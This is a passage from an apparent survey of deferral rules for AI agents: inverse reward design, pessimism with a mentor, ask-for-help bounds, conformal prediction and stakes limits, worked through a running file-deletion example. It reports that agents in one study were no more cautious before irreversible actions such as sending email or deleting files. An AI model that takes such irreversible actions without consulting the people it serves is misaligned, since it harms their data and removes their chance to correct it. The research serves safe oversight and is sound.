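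How serious a mistake would be also had little effect on whether the models held back. Liu and colleagues compared tasks that change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, with tasks that only require a report. In the versions where the models should have held back, they refused or asked in 63% of replies for the first kind and 62% for the second. In the off-switch game, the incentive to ask grows with the possible loss, so an agent following it would ask more readily before an irreversible action. These agents did not, so designers who want that caution have to build it in.

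## Deferral rules that do not rely on a learned confidence score

One way to build in that caution is to use a deferral rule that still protects people when a network misjudges its own uncertainty. Researchers have developed several such rules, which rely on explicit hypotheses, a measure of similarity or a set of labelled examples. Each rule depends on an assumption and leads the system to ask the person some unnecessary questions.

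### Planning for the worst hypothesis

Designers often write a reward for the situations they have in mind and forget about others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the goal itself. In its example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot, Rob, to reach a target while preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so she writes no penalty for it, and then Rob encounters some.

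The method describes a route by its features, such as how many squares of dirt, grass and lava it crosses. A route's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight, and Rob has to infer the weights that Alice really has in mind. He assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it produces behavior she likes in the environment she designed it for:

P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(b × w·φ)

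Here φ lists the average features of the routes that the written reward produces in that environment, and b measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(b × w·φ) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums the exponential over every reward Alice could have written. Each term requires solving a planning problem, so the researchers approximate the sum. Alice's environment contains no lava, so lava's entry in φ is zero whatever reward she writes. The weight on lava therefore drops out of the formula, and Rob's belief about that weight stays at its prior.

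Rob then draws a sample of possible weights from this belief and picks the route with the highest worst-case total reward across the sample. Suppose each dirt square has a reward of −0.1 and the sampled weights for lava are −5, 0 and 5. A detour over ten dirt squares totals −1 under every weight. A shortcut over six dirt squares and two lava squares totals −0.6 on average but −10.6 at worst. Rob takes the detour, whereas a robot that maximised the average would take the shortcut.

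This rule is more sensitive to small doubts than the off-switch game. In an earlier example, an assistant with exact inference valued deleting a shared folder at 4, with a standard deviation of 2, and deleted it without asking. If it sampled 100 possible weights and judged the deletion by the worst one, there would be a 90% chance that at least one made the deletion harmful.

In grid simulations, robots that used this method entered lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree, because the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

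These tests gave Rob a separate feature for lava, which is unrealistic if Alice never thought of it. In a harder version, each square produced 50 numbers drawn from a distribution specific to its terrain, and Alice fitted her reward to examples of the familiar terrains. Many sets of weights on those numbers matched her reward equally well but gave lava different values. Some made lava very bad, so Rob still avoided it. He did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could label lava as a target, and the reward was no longer a weighted sum of the 50 numbers.

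The method can therefore work without a feature called "lava", but it needs features in which lava looks different and a set of hypotheses that includes something close to the true goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it to do badly if the robot describes terrain only by its red, green and blue values, because probably no weighted sum of those represents what Alice wants. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot also has to know the environment the designer had in mind, the rewards she could have chosen and how the robot would plan with each of them.

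Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, since a reward is only good or bad compared with something. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes one option, which is to compare each state with some baseline features. If the baseline is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay there when its hypotheses disagree, which is a natural time to ask a human.

The robot Rob avoids a giant pot of gold for the same reason that he avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to fixing this. A robot that asked about unfamiliar things instead of avoiding them would ask about every one that affected its route, including the harmless ones.

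### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply worst-case planning to an agent that can hand decisions to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent keeps a list of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from any sequence of actions. At every step it does the following:

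1. It updates the probability of each world-model by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the most probable models until they cover a fixed share c of its belief, such as 95%.
3. It rates each plan by its expected reward under the worst of these models and finds the plan with the highest rating.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. If this exceeds the best plan's rating by a random margin, or if that rating is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

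Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as the loss of someone's only copy of a file. The chance that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time is at most

(1 − c) / w

where w is the prior probability of a world-model that matches the real world until the event happens and pays nothing afterwards. No observation can favour the real world over this model before the event, because the two make the same predictions. As long as the model is among those the agent considers, any plan that causes the event gets a rating of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks. The designers never have to say which events are bad.

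This generality requires the agent to be very cautious. If w is one in a million and the designers want the chance to be below 1%, the agent has to consider models that cover 99.999999% of its belief. It will then take many far-fetched dangers seriously, and the theorem applies equally to losing a photo archive and opening a new file format for the first time. The agent eventually stops asking needless questions, but Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long that takes.

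Their proofs assume that the real world and the mentor's policy are both on the agent's lists. This is a mild assumption if the list contains every world that a computer could simulate, but then the agent can't do the calculation in practice. A shorter list makes the calculation feasible but may leave out the truth, as in Carey's game, where the robot's list of payoffs lacked the harmful one. The theorem also protects only against events that have never happened before, so if the owner once deletes an only copy while acting as mentor, it no longer protects against the agent doing the same.

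Unlike the human in the off-switch game, the mentor acts instead of approving a proposal. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if he would be unlikely to take those actions himself.

### Limiting both catastrophes and questions

A guarantee of long-run safety is of little use if the agent constantly asks for help in the meantime. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how the risk of catastrophe and the number of questions change with the number of decisions, T. The payoff of each decision is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, so the chance of avoiding it altogether is the product of the payoffs. A 99.9% chance per step gives only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

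They first prove that without further assumptions, any agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of its decisions can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million decisions and 1,000 questions. The agent has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. Each mistake carries at most a one in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

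The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn. It also requires what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, the risk of repeating it in another is at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some constant L. The agent uses two kinds of question:

1. It asks at random on a fixed share of its decisions and gives less weight to rules that disagree with the mentor's answers.
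2. On every decision, it picks an action using one of the rules. It then finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action, and asks if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. As T grows, the agent's total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's falls to zero, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks the mentor for help.

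The rate at which this happens depends on n, the number of dimensions used to describe a situation. With the parameter setting used in the theorem, the agent asks at random on a share 1/T^(1/(4n+2)) of its decisions, and the distance check leads to more questions.

| Dimensions | Random questions, as a share of a million decisions | Decisions needed to bring that share to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10^6 |
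| 2 | 25% | 10^10 |
| 10 | 72% | 10^42 |

Neural networks often represent each input with hundreds of numbers, so an agent that followed the theorem literally would ask for help with nearly everything. A practical version would need to represent each situation with far fewer numbers or provide much weaker guarantees.

The agent doesn't have to know L. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a novelty detector could supply the distance, but this would bring back the problems of those detectors. Two folders that are identical except that one contains a will are very close together but differ greatly in risk, so L has to be enormous for the assumption to hold. The bound on extra risk grows in proportion to L.

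*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions cannot be undone. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and cannot tell which is which without help. With a mentor and local generalization, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and the fraction of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero.

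The paper compares the agent's reward with the reward the mentor would have received from the same starting point. Earlier guarantees, including Cohen and Hutter's, made this comparison only from the state the agent had reached. An agent could therefore count as successful after an irreversible mistake, because even the mentor could do no better from there. However, the new guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

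### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns any model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to build KnowNo, a robot planner that decides when to ask its user for help. For an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave", KnowNo works like this:

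1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each option a probability.
3. Beforehand, the researchers labelled the correct option in about 400 example scenarios and recorded 1 minus the probability that the model gave to it. For a target success rate of 85%, the cutoff q is the 341st smallest of these 400 numbers.
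4. In a new scenario, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user to choose.

If q is 0.8, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the system keeps both and the robot asks a human.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its number is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined order, so it has at least an 85% chance of being among the 341 smallest. If it is, the correct option is in the set and the user can pick it. The researchers use a slightly stricter cutoff than this so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

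KnowNo still uses the language model's probabilities, but its guarantee doesn't require them to be accurate. Poor confidence scores make the robot ask for help more often instead of making more mistakes. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was strongly biased towards the last two options, the plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the share of scenarios in which the robot needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

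The robot asks for help often even with the better model. On a task of sorting toy food with a 75% target, it asked on 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, though the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. With a rule that added up the model's raw probabilities until they reached a threshold, the robot needed help in every trial to reach the same rate of correct plans.

For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct step. This avoids the problem Lin and colleagues describe, in which an agent is calibrated at every step but not over the whole task.

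The guarantee is an average over scenarios, so a robot that fails on every scenario of a rare kind can still meet an 85% target. It also assumes that the user answers correctly and that the robot can carry out its plans. In a test with a real robot in an office kitchen, 87% of the plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

### When the new cases differ from the calibration cases

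The ranking argument requires the examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the model gives lower probabilities to correct options in a new home, the new scenario's number will tend to rank near the top, and the set will leave out the correct option more than 15% of the time. Coverage fell this way in Lawal and colleagues' engineering tests.

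Several extensions relax the assumption. If only the inputs have changed, designers can weight each calibration example by how much more common its kind of input has become. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) restates that this weighting is valid only if designers know the ratio between each input's new and old frequencies. They can't calculate that ratio for a kind of input that never appeared before.

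Weighting also makes the calibration set effectively smaller. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the spread in coverage as inversely proportional to the square root of the effective number of examples. If 10 of the 400 examples carry nearly all the weight, the spread is about six times larger than with equal weights.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) weight examples by amounts the designer fixes in advance, such as more for recent examples, and prove that this loses much less coverage when the data drift (*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*). *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification* (2022) explains that the bound on this loss is tight only if the heavily weighted examples resemble the new case. Designers therefore need to judge similarity here too.

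A different approach is to adjust the cutoff while the system is in use. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, have a robot predict a range for each movement and check it against a person's answers, which arrive only some of the time. The width q of the range changes by

(γ / p) × (miss − α)

after each answer. Here γ is a step size, p is the probability of getting an answer at that moment, α is the tolerated miss rate, and "miss" is 1 if the person's movement fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1, a miss widens the range nine times as much as a hit narrows it. Dividing by p makes an answer that the robot gets one time in ten count ten times as much.

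In the long run, the miss rate approaches α for any sequence of data. In one experiment, a robot had learned to wipe away a drawn line with straight strokes, and the person teaching it then switched to zigzags. The robot's range widened and it asked for help more often than a robot that relied on an ensemble's disagreement, so it learned the new stroke faster.

What the person wanted changed while the scene looked the same, and a novelty detector cannot pick up such a change. The method reacts to the person's answers instead of the appearance of the input. However, it reacts only after at least one answer has contradicted the robot, and it needs some answers when the robot would not have asked. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee is about the long run, while real deployments are finite.

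Coverage can hold under a distribution shift without any of these corrections. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains a language-model planner to produce smaller sets of options. On missions from a distribution not used for training or calibration, coverage stayed at the target level and the planner needed less help. This result is encouraging, but standard conformal theory does not guarantee coverage under such a shift.

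### Stakes limits and random questions

Designers can also set rules for when a system should ask that don't require estimating uncertainty. Under a stakes limit, the system asks before any action that could do more than a set amount of harm. In the earlier example of 1,000 folders, the owner wants to keep 20. Suppose the file assistant can check whether a folder has a backup, and that 100 folders have none, including 15 of the 20 the owner wants. Restoring a folder from a backup counts as a loss of 5, the same as asking a question, and losing one for good counts as a loss of 50.

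An assistant that asks about all 100 folders without a backup costs the owner 525, of which 500 is for questions and 25 is for restoring folders. One that never asks costs her 775. If losing a folder costs 500 instead of 50, the first total stays at 525 and the second rises to 7,525. The first assistant asks 85 needless questions, but the result doesn't depend on its ability to tell which folders she values.

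A stakes limit only works if the system measures the stakes reliably. A program can check whether a backup exists, but a network's guess about how much a message might offend someone is another learned score. Small harms can also add up below the limit. In Plaut and colleagues' impossibility proof, each mistake carries a tiny risk, so a limit on the expected harm of one action would allow all of them. Learning also doesn't reduce the number of questions, because the system still asks about every high-stakes action.

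Asking for help at random catches the same share of harmful actions however familiar they look. This protects poorly against a single irreversible action, since an assistant that asks before deleting a random 9% of folders will stop only 9% of the bad deletions. Trinh and colleagues found that random asking beat confidence measures in CoinRun. It did well there partly because the agent had many chances to get help before its mistake. Designers can also use the answers to random questions to estimate how often the system is wrong when it is confident.

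| Rule | When the system asks | What it secures | What it depends on | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case planning (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | A plan is bad under some hypothesis that fits the written reward | Avoided unforeseen lava in simulations | The hypotheses include the true goal, and the features reveal the novelty | Every harmless novelty that affects the plan |
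| Pessimism with a mentor (Cohen and Hutter) | The mentor might do better than the plan's worst plausible result | The agent rarely causes anything for the first time | The real world is on the agent's list, and the computation is feasible | Many at first, with no known limit |
| Similarity check (Plaut and colleagues) | No similar past case supports the action, and sometimes at random | Total risk approaches the mentor's | Similar situations need similar actions | A falling share, but very slowly with many dimensions |
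| Conformal prediction (Ren and colleagues) | More than one option passes the cutoff | A chosen average success rate | New cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases | More when the model is weaker |
| Stakes limit | The possible harm exceeds a limit | The person reviews every such action | The system measures stakes correctly | Every harmless high-stakes action |
| Random asking | At a fixed rate | The same share of all harmful actions | Nothing about the input | Nearly all, if harm is rare |

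The first row describes a modified robot that asks a person about uncertain terrain instead of avoiding it, as the original does. Every rule also depends on the quality of the person's answers.

### Do these rules solve the problem or move it?

A supporter of deference through uncertainty can argue that these rules answer the objection that a neural network's reported uncertainty would not rise enough in unfamiliar situations. KnowNo reached its target with a badly biased language model, Rob's doubt about lava came from what Alice had left out, and Cohen and Hutter's agent needs no description of the dangers it avoids. On this view, unreliable learned confidence is an engineering problem with known remedies.

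A critic can reply that the remedies only move the problem. The designer still has to supply a set of hypotheses, a measure of similarity or a calibration set, and the protection fails when that component doesn't capture the relevant distinction. Hadfield-Menell proves a related result in his dissertation about a robot whose model of a person's preferences omits something she cares about. With positive probability, the robot keeps taking worse actions than it could indefinitely, even with more observations.

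The folder of installers that the owner now needs for a legal dispute is a useful test. Suppose nothing that the assistant can read mentions the dispute:

- Worst-case planning leads to deletion, because every feature of the folder is familiar and the records settle its value.
- The similarity check also allows deletion, since the nearest past case is an almost identical folder that the owner was happy to lose.
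- Conformal prediction gives the folder the same score as similar calibration examples, so the assistant deletes it, and the mistake falls within the tolerated 15%.
- Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers only events that the agent's own record can identify. To protect this folder, the agent would have to treat the deletion of each particular folder as a new event and ask about all of them.

A stakes limit would save the folder if the folder had no backup, and asking at random would save it 9% of the time. Online adjustment would help only after the owner had objected to something. The critic is therefore right about changes that do not show up in the input.

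The critic's argument is weaker when the input does contain a clue, because moving the problem can make it easier to solve. A designer can read through 400 calibration examples, notice that none involves a shared folder, and add some. She can test a similarity measure on pairs of folders that are identical except that one contains a will. She can't inspect a network's weights this way to find what it is wrongly confident about. These checks still require her to think of shared folders and wills, so they help with novelty that somebody foresaw and with gradual changes that the person's answers reveal.

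The rules can also be combined to make up for each other's weaknesses. The assistant could ask about every folder without a backup, use conformal prediction for the rest, and add a few random questions to supply the answers that online adjustment needs. The main drawback is that questions take up the person's attention. Someone who has approved 85 harmless deletions in a row may approve the next one without reading it, so needless questions can make the answers to useful ones less reliable. In the off-switch game, this corresponds to a higher β, and a system with an accurate estimate of β would then have less reason to ask.
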